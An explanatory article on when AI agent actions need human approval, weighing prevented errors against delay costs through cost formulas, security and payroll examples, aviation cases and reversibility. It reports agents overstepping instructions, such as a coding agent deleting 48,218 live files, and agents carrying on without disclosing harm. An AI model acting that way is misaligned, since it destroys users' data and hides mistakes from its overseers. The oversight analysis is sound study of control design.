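# Human approval of AI agent actions: when it prevents harm and when the delay causes it

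## What a review point is and where it can sit

A review point is any place in a workflow where a person checks what an AI agent will do, is doing or has done. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by changing a payroll record or disconnecting a computer. Organisations that use agents must decide which actions need a person's approval first, and governments have started to advise them. In January 2026, Singapore launched a governance framework for agents that, according to FutureCIO, calls for defined checkpoints where a human must give approval.

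The idea is much older than today's AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation for sharing control of undersea vehicles between a human operator and a computer. At level one the person does everything. Over the next three levels the computer offers options, narrows them down and then recommends one. At level five it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level six it tells the person first and leaves time to stop the action. At level seven it acts and then reports. Above that it reports less and less, and at level ten it decides for itself whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

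A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This fits agents well, since an agent may read employee records freely but still need permission to change one.

Agents increase the variety of actions that may need approval. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) point out in *Agent-Native Applications* that developers of conventional software write its behaviour in advance, in code and workflow rules. A company can therefore list the steps that need approval and build the approval into the software. An agent chooses its steps at run time, including steps that nobody listed, so the question of approval can come up dozens of times in one task, each time for a different kind of action.

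### Agents, tool calls and two examples

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use while it works on a task. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result, and adjusts, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs a person. The model runs inside a harness, the software that holds its instructions and limits.

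The model cannot touch a payroll system directly. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, and other software carries it out. Every approval mechanism depends on the gap between the request and its execution. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to outside systems, gives the example of a weather lookup. The call contains little more than the tool's name and the location, New York, and the server sends back the temperature. AG-UI, a protocol that links agents to the applications people use, also has the application execute what the agent requests.

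Two invented cases will serve as examples from here on.

The first is an agent in a human resources department. It receives a message from an employee's email account asking the company to pay her salary into a new bank account. The agent looks up her record and proposes a tool call to replace the old account number with the new one. If a thief wrote the message and the change goes through, the thief gets her next salary. If she wrote it herself, a day's wait for approval usually does no harm, because payroll runs once a month.

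The second is a security agent that reads alerts from a company's computers. At three in the morning, a laptop in the sales department starts an unfamiliar program and tries passwords on other machines. The agent proposes cutting the laptop off from the network, which security teams call containment. If the alert is right, an attacker can use each minute of waiting to reach another system. Cutting off the laptop over a false alarm would make a salesperson lose some of the morning's work.

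### One request, from proposal to execution

Suppose the company requires approval for changes to bank details. When the model produces a tool call to make such a change, the harness holds it. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns the pending request with a saved copy of its state. After a person approves or rejects the request, the same run resumes from that saved state.

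*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes the steps in between. The request must include the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and any constraints that apply. The system must then work out who has the authority to decide and reach that person through a suitable channel. In the bank case, a payroll officer might see the original message beside the old and new account numbers. If she approves, the payroll system changes the record and returns a result, and the agent can write to the employee. If she refuses, the record stays unchanged, and the agent might propose asking the employee to confirm in person.

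A pause is more reliable when it sits outside the model, because an instruction such as "always ask before changing bank details" works only as long as the model follows it. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that halts any call whose risk score exceeds a threshold. The task stays pending even if the system restarts. Companies cannot assume that their tools come with such a gateway. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require any particular way of asking.

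### Four forms of review

| Form | When the person acts | What the agent does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Before the action | Stops, and cannot take the action until the person says yes |
| Monitoring with a stop | While the agent works | Keeps acting unless the person interrupts |
| After-the-fact review | Once the action is complete | Has finished, and may be busy with something else |
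| Standing rule | In advance, for a whole kind of action | Proceeds, asks or refuses according to the rule |

Most people use "human in the loop" to mean an approval gate, but *Human Agency and Oversight* uses it to mean a person's ability to intervene in every decision a system makes, which would defeat the purpose of most agents. In practice, gates cover only some actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public corpus of specifications for agents that work in loops and found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated where an action was destructive or touched live systems, money or outside parties. Commercial products use gates too. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of the 21 agent systems they analysed. Holding an agent at a gate can take little computing power. Cloudflare, which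 hosts agents for other companies, offers a gate that can wait for months without keeping the agent running, but the wait still sacrifices whatever the action was supposed to achieve in the meantime.

Under monitoring with a stop, or "human on the loop", the agent acts unless a person stops it. The security agent would isolate laptops by itself while an analyst watched, ready to stop it if it began cutting off the whole sales department. The work does not wait for approval, but stopping it can take time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from public information that AI monitors check an agent's conversation within about 30 minutes of its completion, and that staff then have about 30 minutes to dismiss a warning or pause the agent. Until they do, the agent can carry on with whatever triggered the warning. People seem to move towards this form of oversight as they gain experience.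 Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often when something looks odd.

After-the-fact review is often the weakest of the four, but it can still prevent harm if it happens before the action takes effect. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the system commits them. Similarly, a payroll officer who reads the day's bank changes every evening is reviewing finished actions, but she can still stop a fraud if she reads the list before the payroll run.

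A standing rule lets a person make the decision in advance. In Anthropic's products, a user can let the agent read a calendar at any time and still require approval before it sends an invitation. Rules can also determine which requests reach a review point. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that forbid actions first, then the rules that allow them, and sending whatever is left to a person. That way, a broad permission cannot override a narrow prohibition. Users also create standing rules without quite noticing. Many approval prompts offer an "always allow" button, and Wang and colleagues observe that each click on it permanently widens what the agent may do without asking.

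Most workflows will need several of these review points at once. An automated reviewer, which is a separate AI model, can also allow or block actions in place of a person.

### Approving an action, approving a plan, and being told

A reviewer at a gate may see one action or many. Wang and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks a coding agent to reorganise a login module and then faces dozens of prompts, one for each file change and command. People stop reading prompts that come this often, a decline in attention called approval fatigue. One remedy is to batch similar actions into a single request, and another is to ask for approval once, for the whole plan. In the Plan Mode of Anthropic's coding agent, the user reads, edits and approves the plan before the agent carries it out, and can still interrupt later.

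Plan approval suits questions of strategy, which is where Anthropic finds that users most want a say, but it is poor at catching wrong details. A plan for the HR agent might read "verify the request, update the bank details, confirm with the employee", and a sensible officer would approve it. The account number, which is the only thing a thief needs to change, appears later, in the tool call. Agents also run into situations that their plans did not cover. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* cites an empirical study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that the human check belongs on the irreversible step. For the bank change, the officer should review the tool call containing the account number before it runs, even if she has already approved the plan.

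Notifying a person after an agent acts lets them review the action but not veto it, as approval would. This difference is easy to miss in a product's settings menu. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers: the agent performs safe ones without asking; performs recoverable ones and notifies the user, who can undo them; and waits for permission before the rest. The scheme is reasonable, but the guide places sending an email in the middle tier, and nobody can undo an email that the recipient has read.

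Sheridan and Verplank's level six lies between the two. The security agent could announce that it will isolate the laptop in two minutes unless somebody objects. Anyone who is awake can then veto the action, but silence counts as consent.

### Where the time goes

The delay of an approval has four parts:

delay = noticing + queueing + judging + executing

**Noticing** is the time before the right person sees the request. It depends more on the channel and the hour than on the agent. Cheng and Cheng suggest text messages or workplace chat for urgent approvals, and email or a dashboard for the rest. A request about the laptop sent to a dashboard at three in the morning will wait until somebody arrives for work.

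**Queueing** is the time a request spends behind other requests, and it grows faster than people expect. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the effect as a congestion cost, in which every extra minute a reviewer spends on one item delays all the items behind it. In a textbook calculation, one reviewer receives ten requests an hour, arriving at random, and her reviews average five minutes with a wide (exponential) spread. The average request waits 25 minutes before she opens it. If her reviews average five and a half minutes instead, the average wait rises to about an hour.

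Real queues show the same pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed code changes at one company as AI increased their number. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes that got a substantive human review took about 63 hours or more to complete. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times recovered, but mainly because the share of changes that got substantive review fell from about 48% to 21%. A company that looked only at its average turnaround would have missed that decline. The data are observational, and the monthly figures are noisy.

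**Judging** is what people usually picture as approval, though it may be the shortest part. Its length depends on what the reviewer has to find out. Comparing two account numbers takes seconds but doesn't show who sent the message. Phoning the employee on a number already on file is a much better check, but it could take a day. In the laptop case, an analyst might need to check whether a colleague was running a legitimate test.

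**Executing** the approved action comes last, and the delay it adds can matter. A command to isolate a laptop takes time to reach it, and by then the attacker may have moved to another machine, so the action the analyst approved may no longer be the right one.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a paper on agents in regulated finance, offers a simple model of what gates do to a whole stream of cases. Let *L* be the automated processing time, *W* the additional time for human review, and *p* the share of cases that never go to a person. The expected time per case is

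*pL* + (1 − *p*)(*L* + *W*) = *L* + (1 − *p*)*W*

If automated processing takes one minute, review takes four hours and one case in ten goes to a person, the average time per case is 25 minutes. Halving the share of cases that need review saves 12 minutes on average, while making the agent twice as fast saves only half a minute. Nine in ten cases finish in one minute and the tenth, which for the security agent may well be the attack, takes just over four hours, so no case takes close to the average time.

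Many uses of agents can tolerate some delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found in a survey that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 cases it studied through interviews needed real-time answers. But those figures cover tolerance for the agent's own response time, not for a four-hour wait for someone to approve an action.

Somebody also has to decide beforehand what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the choices as reminding the person, falling back on a safe default or abandoning the action. OpenAI's advice on authorised cybersecurity work is to refuse the action when a review times out. Refusal is a good default for the bank details, because the salary keeps going to the old account. For the laptop, refusal leaves a machine that an attacker may control on the network until morning.

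## Weighing a mistake against a delay

An approval gate prevents the loss from each wrong action the reviewer stops, but it also takes up the reviewer's time, delays correct actions and sometimes blocks one by mistake. Simple algebra is enough to compare the losses it prevents with the losses it causes.

The approach goes back to Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). To decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures, they weighed how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are and how bad each outcome would be. The time a decision takes also matters at an approval gate, but this analysis considered only accuracy, as Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) note.

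### When a gate pays for itself

Suppose an agent's action has a chance *p* of being wrong, and a wrong action that goes through costs *L* dollars. Without an approval gate, the average loss per action is *pL*.

With a gate, one of four things happens:

- The action is wrong and the reviewer stops it. She does this for a share *r* of wrong actions, which is her catch rate, and the company loses nothing.
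- The action is wrong and she approves it. The loss is *L*.
- The action is right and she refuses it. This happens to a share *f* of right actions, and each refusal costs *B*, whatever the action would have been worth.
- The action is right and she approves it after a wait of *t*. The wait costs *D*(*t*).

Her time costs *c* in every case. The average loss per action with the gate is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)[*fB* + (1 − *f*)*D*(*t*)] + *c*

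The gate pays if this is smaller than *pL*, which rearranges to

***prL* > (1 − *p*)[*fB* + (1 − *f*)*D*(*t*)] + *c***

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side covers mistaken refusals, delays and the reviewer's time. The factor (1 − *p*) is included because delay does harm only when the action is right, and delaying a theft, for example, does none.

The harm from waiting, *D*(*t*), rarely grows at a steady rate. For a change of bank details, it stays at zero until the payroll run and then jumps, while during an attack it rises from the first second.

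*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly splits expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. A gate reduces the second factor, cutting the chance that a wrong action does harm from 1 to 1 − *r*. The paper assumes that failures are equally common however much a company automates, and the inequality makes the same assumption about *p*. This won't always hold, because a thief who knows that a payroll officer checks bank changes may try something else, and a developer who counts on the officer may take less care with the agent.

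### Illustration: changing bank details

The figures in this case and the next two are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose one in 200 requests to change an account number is fraudulent (*p* = 0.5%) and each fraud costs $6,000. The payroll officer catches 80% of frauds and wrongly refuses 1% of honest requests, and each wrong refusal costs $50 in extra work. Her time costs $3 per request, and a short wait costs nothing.

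- The gate saves 0.005 × 0.8 × $6,000 = **$24** per request.
- It costs 0.995 × 0.01 × $50 + $3, or about **$3.50**.

The gate is well worth having if the officer actually checks. If she approves almost everything out of habit and catches only 5% of frauds, the gate saves $1.50 but costs $3.50. It breaks even when she catches about 12%.

The timing of the request can also change whether the gate is worthwhile. Suppose the request arrives on the afternoon before the payroll run, and the employee has already closed her old account. A day's wait could leave her without pay. With the other figures unchanged, the gate does more harm than good once the delay costs more than about $21 per honest request. The company could then drop the gate or, more sensibly, have an officer review late requests within the hour.

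*L* must also include the employee's losses for the calculation to give a sensible answer. If the company refuses to reimburse a stolen salary, the employee loses the $6,000 and it doesn't appear in the company's accounts. A manager who counts only the company's losses could then set *L* near zero and conclude that a $3 check is wasteful.

### Illustration: isolating a laptop

Suppose the alert about the sales laptop has a 10% chance of being a false alarm. Isolating the machine when there is no attack costs $500 in lost work. An analyst would recognise 90% of false alarms. If an attacker reaches another system, the damage is $200,000.

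The cost of waiting depends on breakout time, the time between an attacker's first access and the move to a second system. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). Suppose breakout times follow an exponential distribution with that average. This is a convenient assumption, because under it the chance of a breakout in the next minute is always the same, and nobody has to know when the attacker got in. The cost of waiting *t* minutes is then

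*D*(*t*) = $200,000 × (1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/29</sup>)

To favor the gate, we assume that the analyst's time is free (*c* = 0) and that she never refuses a justified isolation (*f* = 0). She answers after 15 minutes.

- The gate saves 0.1 × 0.9 × $500 = **$45**.
- The attacker has a 40% chance of spreading within 15 minutes, which costs about $80,800 on average. The attack is real nine times in ten, so the gate costs about **$72,700**.

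Requiring approval would not be worthwhile here even with a faster analyst. A one-minute wait costs about $6,100, and the wait would have to be less than half a second for approval to prevent more loss than the delay causes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without estimating losses. It divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, human approval of each action is not an option. This test is easy to apply, but it assumes a fixed deadline. In the laptop example, the chance of stopping the attacker falls gradually, and an analyst who answers in five minutes will usually be in time. Waiting for her still causes far more harm on average than it prevents, because isolating a laptop by mistake does so little harm.

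### Illustration: isolating a server the whole company needs

Now suppose the same alert, still with a 10% chance of being false, concerns a server that handles all of the company's orders. Isolating it by mistake would cost $1 million. Everything else stays the same.

The gate now saves 0.1 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = **$90,000**. A 15-minute wait still costs about $72,700, so the gate comes out ahead by about $17,300. If *S* is the cost of a spreading attack and *τ* the average breakout time, and *f* and *c* are still zero, the longest worthwhile wait is

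*t** = −*τ* ln[1 − *prL* / ((1 − *p*)*S*)]

For the server, this is 29 × ln 2, or about 20 minutes. If *prL* were at least (1 − *p*)*S*, the gate would be worth any wait.

The attacker, the alert and the analyst are the same as in the laptop case. Only the damage from a wrong isolation differs, but that raises the longest worthwhile wait from under a second to 20 minutes, so a single rule for "security actions" would be wrong for one of the two cases.

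A less careful review can be the better choice. Suppose the analyst could spend two minutes on the server alert and recognise half of the false alarms, instead of spending 15 and recognising 90%. The quick review would save $50,000 and cost about $12,000, for a gain of about $38,000, compared with $17,300 for the thorough one. When delay is expensive, the company should look for the length of review with the largest gain, which may be much shorter than the longest wait it could justify.

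The 20-minute limit is also meant for planning and would work poorly as a countdown timer. Under the exponential assumption, an analyst who has already taken 20 minutes is in the same position as at the start, so the decision depends on how much longer she will need. If the company can see that nothing has spread by then, the chance of a false alarm rises from 10% to about 18%, because a real attack would have spread about half the time.

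### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The inequality compares a gate with no gate and assumes that an agent without a gate would act, though the agent could also do nothing.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a rule for deciding whether a program should act, ask the user first, or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar for them. For each choice, Horvitz took the value of the outcome if the user wanted help and the value if the user didn't, multiplied each by its probability, and added the results. The program should make the choice with the highest total.

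On a graph, each choice is a straight line that runs from its value when the user certainly doesn't want help to its value when he certainly does. Acting has the steepest line because it is the best choice if he wants help and the worst if he doesn't. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action and less useful than a wanted one, so its line lies between the others at both ends. The lines cross at two threshold probabilities. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

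The same method works for the security agent. Let *q* be the probability that the attack is real, and suppose again that an analyst takes 15 minutes and recognises 90% of false alarms. For the server, the average losses are:

- isolate at once: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000
- ask first: *q* × $80,800 + (1 − *q*) × $100,000
- leave it connected: *q* × $200,000

Comparing these, and the equivalent sums for the laptop, gives the best choice at each probability of a real attack:

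| Machine | Leave it connected | Ask first | Isolate at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Below 46% | 46% to 92% | Above 92% |
| Laptop | Below 0.04% | 0.04% to 0.6% | Above 0.6% |

At a 90% chance of a real attack, the server is just inside the range where asking is better, and the laptop is well inside the range where immediate isolation is better. The table also shows a case that the inequality doesn't cover. If the chance of a real attack on the server were 40%, asking would be much better than isolating it at once, but leaving it connected would be slightly better than either, so an approval gate can look good merely because the action it controls is a bad idea.

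Horvitz let the thresholds vary with the situation. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so the program should act at a lower probability that the user wants help. If the user didn't answer its question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and withdrew.

### Must a person always have the final say?

Some people will reject the laptop result on principle. In aviation the principle has a well-known wording, which Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, quotes in order to dispute it: "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". Applied to agents, the argument for it runs roughly like this:

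1. A person must answer for what an agent does.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for an action that they had no power to refuse.
3. A person judges doubtful cases better than the agent does.
4. The person can reach that judgement before it is too late.
5. So every action with serious consequences should wait for a person's approval.

The claim about responsibility is sound, and the three illustrations don't contradict it. The claim about the power to refuse is also reasonable, but people can use that power in advance. Inagaki argues that a machine may take a safety action without an order if the operator has approved such actions beforehand. He gives the example of a Boeing 757 that flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground warning sounded, the pilot pulled up at once with full thrust, but he had left the speed brakes extended. An automatic system could have retracted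 them. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together, so he would have lost nothing by approving automatic retraction before the flight.

People judge better than agents in some cases but not in others. The best reason to expect better judgment from people is that designers can't foresee everything, which Inagaki himself gives as the main reason so many systems still have human operators. But an approval request shows the agent's decision first, which can bias the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system whose decision they see before forming their own.

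The claim about time weakens the argument most, and Inagaki tested it on a decision pilots train for. If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating down the runway, the pilot must either stop or continue the take-off. Under the standard rule, the pilot should reject the take-off below a speed called V1, the last point at which he can begin to stop, and continue from V1 onwards. But he may not know whether the engine has really failed, and aircraft overrun the runway every year after pilots reject take-offs they should have continued.

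Inagaki built a probability model of this choice and proved that it should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine is faulty. In between, who should decide depends on the situation. This fits the inequality well, because each second the pilot spends deciding does more harm as the aircraft speeds up, while his judgement gets no worse.

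The proof depends on its model's assumptions about pilots and warnings. A real case is the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Its designers expected pilots to respond within five seconds, without asking air traffic control, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

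One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from two workstations, with his telephone lines and a visual collision alert out of service for maintenance. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
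| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS advises a climb; the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS advice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

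The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction instead of the automatic one from TCAS, although the controller had less information than TCAS provided. He told them that the other aircraft was on their right when it was coming from their left, and he was busy with another flight by the time the Boeing's crew reported their descent. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. Checking with the controller would not have helped either. The investigators concluded that there may be too little time to check after a TCAS instruction, and that doing so defeats the purpose of the system.

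The Überlingen collision also depended on human decisions, though, because TCAS only advises and pilots fly the aircraft. The Boeing's operator trained its crews to put TCAS first, while the Tupolev's manual put the controller first, so the aircraft collided when one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. This supports settling in advance who has priority at least as much as it supports giving priority to the machine. The International Civil Aviation Organization did both in November 2003, when it ruled that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

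TCAS's task is also easier than an AI agent's. It does one thing, using altitudes and distances that it measures directly. A security agent reads logs and messages, some of which an attacker may have written. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore counts exposure to an adversary as a separate reason to limit automation, alongside the severity of a mistake and how easily someone can undo it. Automation with too much authority has also caused crashes. At Nagoya in 1994, an Airbus pilot accidentally put the autopilot into the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to land without cancelling it. The autopilot countered his inputs until the aircraft stalled.

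The principle that a person should have the final say therefore doesn't hold for every action, but much of the argument for it still applies. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, call the correctness of the principle "context dependent". A person can decide on the action itself when there is time, and otherwise can decide beforehand what the machine may do and keep a way to interrupt it.

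Some fighter aircraft combine human and automatic control. When a crash into the ground is imminent, Inagaki explains, an automatic system warns the pilot to pull up, and it takes control only if he doesn't respond. This lets the pilot act first for as long as it is safe to wait for him. Ordinary drivers may need such a system even more. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (2005), Inagaki imagines a man driving fast on a dark night whose car warns him of an obstacle ahead. He sees nothing and wonders whether it is a false alarm. He would hit the obstacle before he could find out, so the car may have to brake for him.

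### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

The obvious objection is that the numbers are invented. Few companies know how many of their bank-change requests are fraudulent, and none knows exactly what an attack would cost.

Horvitz observed that a designer can set the thresholds directly, without calculating anything, but that doing so still implies a judgement about the values behind them. A company that spends $3.50 per request to guard against a $6,000 loss is acting as if its officer will stop a fraud at least once in every 1,700 requests or so. Having no gate implies that she would stop fraud less often than that.

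More usefully, a decision can be right even when the estimates behind it are badly wrong. The way to find out is to ask how far each figure would have to move, with the others held fixed, before the answer changed:

| Action | Better choice | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Change bank details | Approval gate | Fraud in fewer than 0.07% of requests, a catch rate below 12%, or a loss below about $870 |
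| Isolate the laptop | Act without a 15-minute wait | False alarms above 99.4%, a spreading attack that costs less than about $125, or a needless isolation that costs more than about $800,000 |
| Isolate the server | Approval gate with a 15-minute wait | False alarms below 8%, a catch rate below 73%, or a spreading attack that costs more than about $248,000 |

The bank's approval gate would still be worthwhile if the estimate of fraud were six times too high. An inattentive officer is a greater threat to its value, so a company that can measure only one thing should measure the share of fraud she catches.

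Isolating the laptop immediately is still better even if three of the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, all in favour of waiting for approval. Suppose a needless isolation costs $5,000, a spreading attack costs only $20,000 and breakout takes nearly five hours on average. A 15-minute wait would then save $450 but cost about $910. Only a very noisy alert could realistically change the result. If an alert is false 199 times in 200, an analyst should look first. A company can check its own records for how often the alert is false before it lets the agent act.

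The server result depends heavily on the chance of a false alarm. If it were 5% instead of 10%, the longest worthwhile wait would drop from 20 minutes to about eight. At 20%, no wait would be too long. Nobody can estimate the reliability of a new alert that closely, so the company needs better information more than a better formula. It can collect some by recording what analysts decide and whether they turn out to be right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers should use data on an agent's actual performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its autonomy permanently.

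A harder problem is that the inequality treats each action separately. An agent's unreviewed mistakes can affect its later actions, so the harm from one mistake may depend on how many other actions went unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the expected harm from an unreviewed action as *h*(1 + *βa*), where *h* is the expected harm if errors don't spread, *β* measures how strongly they spread, and *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews. If errors don't spread, the policy with the lowest total cost is to review everything when *h* exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, the best policy can be to review only some actions. In the book's example, *h* is a third of the cost of a review, so no action would seem worth reviewing on its own, but the best policy is to review about a fifth of them.

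Approval fatigue, however, is a reason to add fewer gates. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited, so a new gate takes attention from the existing ones. Suppose the payroll officer also has to approve every change of postal address, and her catch rate for bank fraud slips from 80% to 70%. Her review of each bank change then prevents $3 less fraud on average, which is as much as her time costs, and a calculation for the address gate alone would miss that loss.

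## Which mistakes cannot be undone

An action is reversible if somebody can fully undo its effects, with little work, before they harm anyone. Restoring a database without the last week's orders doesn't fully undo a mistake, and a repair that takes three engineers a weekend is too much work, even if it succeeds. Harm to people outside the company counts too, so a manager can't call an action reversible just because the company's own records are back to normal. There must also be a real person who knows about the mistake and has the access to fix it.

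Some mistakes can be undone only for a limited time. A wrong change to an employee's bank details is reversible until the payroll run sends her salary to the wrong account. Whether a mistake can be undone can also depend on how the agent acts. Railway, a company that hosts databases, gave customers who deleted a storage volume from its dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion. It deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same request through its API, the interface for other software (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

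In the inequality for approval gates, the chance to undo a mistake lowers *L*, the loss from a wrong action that goes through. Suppose somebody notices and reverses a share *u* of these mistakes in time, at a cost of *k* each, and the rest cause harm *H*. Then

*L* = *uk* + (1 − *u*)*H*

For the bank details, *H* is $6,000. If reversing a change costs $20 and the other figures stay the same, the gate costs more than it saves once the company would reverse more than about 86% of frauds without it. An officer who reads the day's changes every evening might catch and reverse that many, though her time also costs money. If nobody can reverse the action, *u* is zero and *L* equals *H*.

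### Severity and reach

Severity is how much harm an action would do if nobody undid it. Reach is how many people, systems or records one action affects. Both are separate from reversibility, and all eight combinations occur:

| Reversible? | Severity | Reach | Example of an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Narrow | Moves one of next month's meetings to the wrong hour |
| Yes | Low | Wide | Renames 5,000 shared files overnight, keeping a list of the old names |
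| Yes | High | Narrow | Enters a thief's account number two weeks before the payroll run |
| Yes | High | Wide | Schedules the customer database for deletion in 48 hours |
| No | Low | Narrow | Misspells a colleague's name in a message |
| No | Low | Wide | Sends all 5,000 employees a reminder with a typing error |
| No | High | Narrow | Emails an employee's diagnosis to her manager |
| No | High | Wide | Publishes every employee's home address |

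Requiring approval for every irreversible action would make a person review many harmless messages. Approval is most useful when an action is both irreversible and severe. When a severe action is reversible, the company mainly needs someone to notice the mistake while it can still be undone.

Waiting for permission can also cause irreversible harm. If the delay lets an attacker spread and steal customer files, nobody can undo the theft.

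### Hard cases

**Nobody knows whether a deletion is reversible until somebody has restored a file from the backup.** TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The agent's test folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The developer used Git, a program that stores old versions of files, but the clean-up destroyed Git's stored copies too. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could not recover their contents. The story rests on the developer's own Reddit post, which has since disappeared, but backups that an agent can delete are common, and they offer little protection against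 it.

**An email that someone has read** can't be taken back, but the sender can sometimes prevent its consequences. If an HR agent announces the wrong time for next week's meeting, a correction the same day prevents nearly all the harm. If it wrongly tells an applicant that she didn't get the job, and she accepts another offer that evening, a later correction won't help. If the mail system holds each message for a few minutes before sending it, the sender can cancel it during that time.

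Recalling a file doesn't reverse the disclosure of personal data in it. The company would have to eliminate every copy outside its control, including downloads, forwarded messages and whatever readers remember, and it can't check that it has succeeded. A deletion is easier to reverse, because the company can restore the record from one good copy. Recalling the file is still worth attempting, because it may stop more people from opening it.

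Leaked passwords and access keys are a partial exception because their owner can replace them, unlike an employee's medical history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that "a leaked credential cannot be unread", but replacing it makes the leaked copy useless. This prevents later misuse but doesn't undo any harm already done with the credential.

Suppose the agent mistakenly suspends an employee's payroll account on the morning of payday, and an administrator restores it the next day with one click. The system's log shows a complete reversal, but her salary arrived late, her rent payment failed and her landlord charged a fee. The company can refund the fee, but that only compensates her for harm she has already suffered. If the agent had suspended the account two weeks earlier, an administrator could have undone the mistake, as long as somebody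 noticed it before payday.

An AI agent can make a thousand small edits to an employee database in a minute. One wrong entry is easy to correct, but if each takes two minutes to find and fix, a thousand take about 33 hours. Restoring the whole database to an earlier state is quicker, but it also erases any correct changes that colleagues have made since, and other systems may already have copied the wrong values. The company should therefore judge how reversible the whole batch is, and a reviewer should see the batch before it starts.

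### What happened in real incidents

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Among cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack and a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. People publish disasters more readily than routine successes, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often agents cause permanent damage. Such damage seems rare in ordinary use, since Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible.

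The reports also show why an undo button may go unused. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware.

#### The inbox

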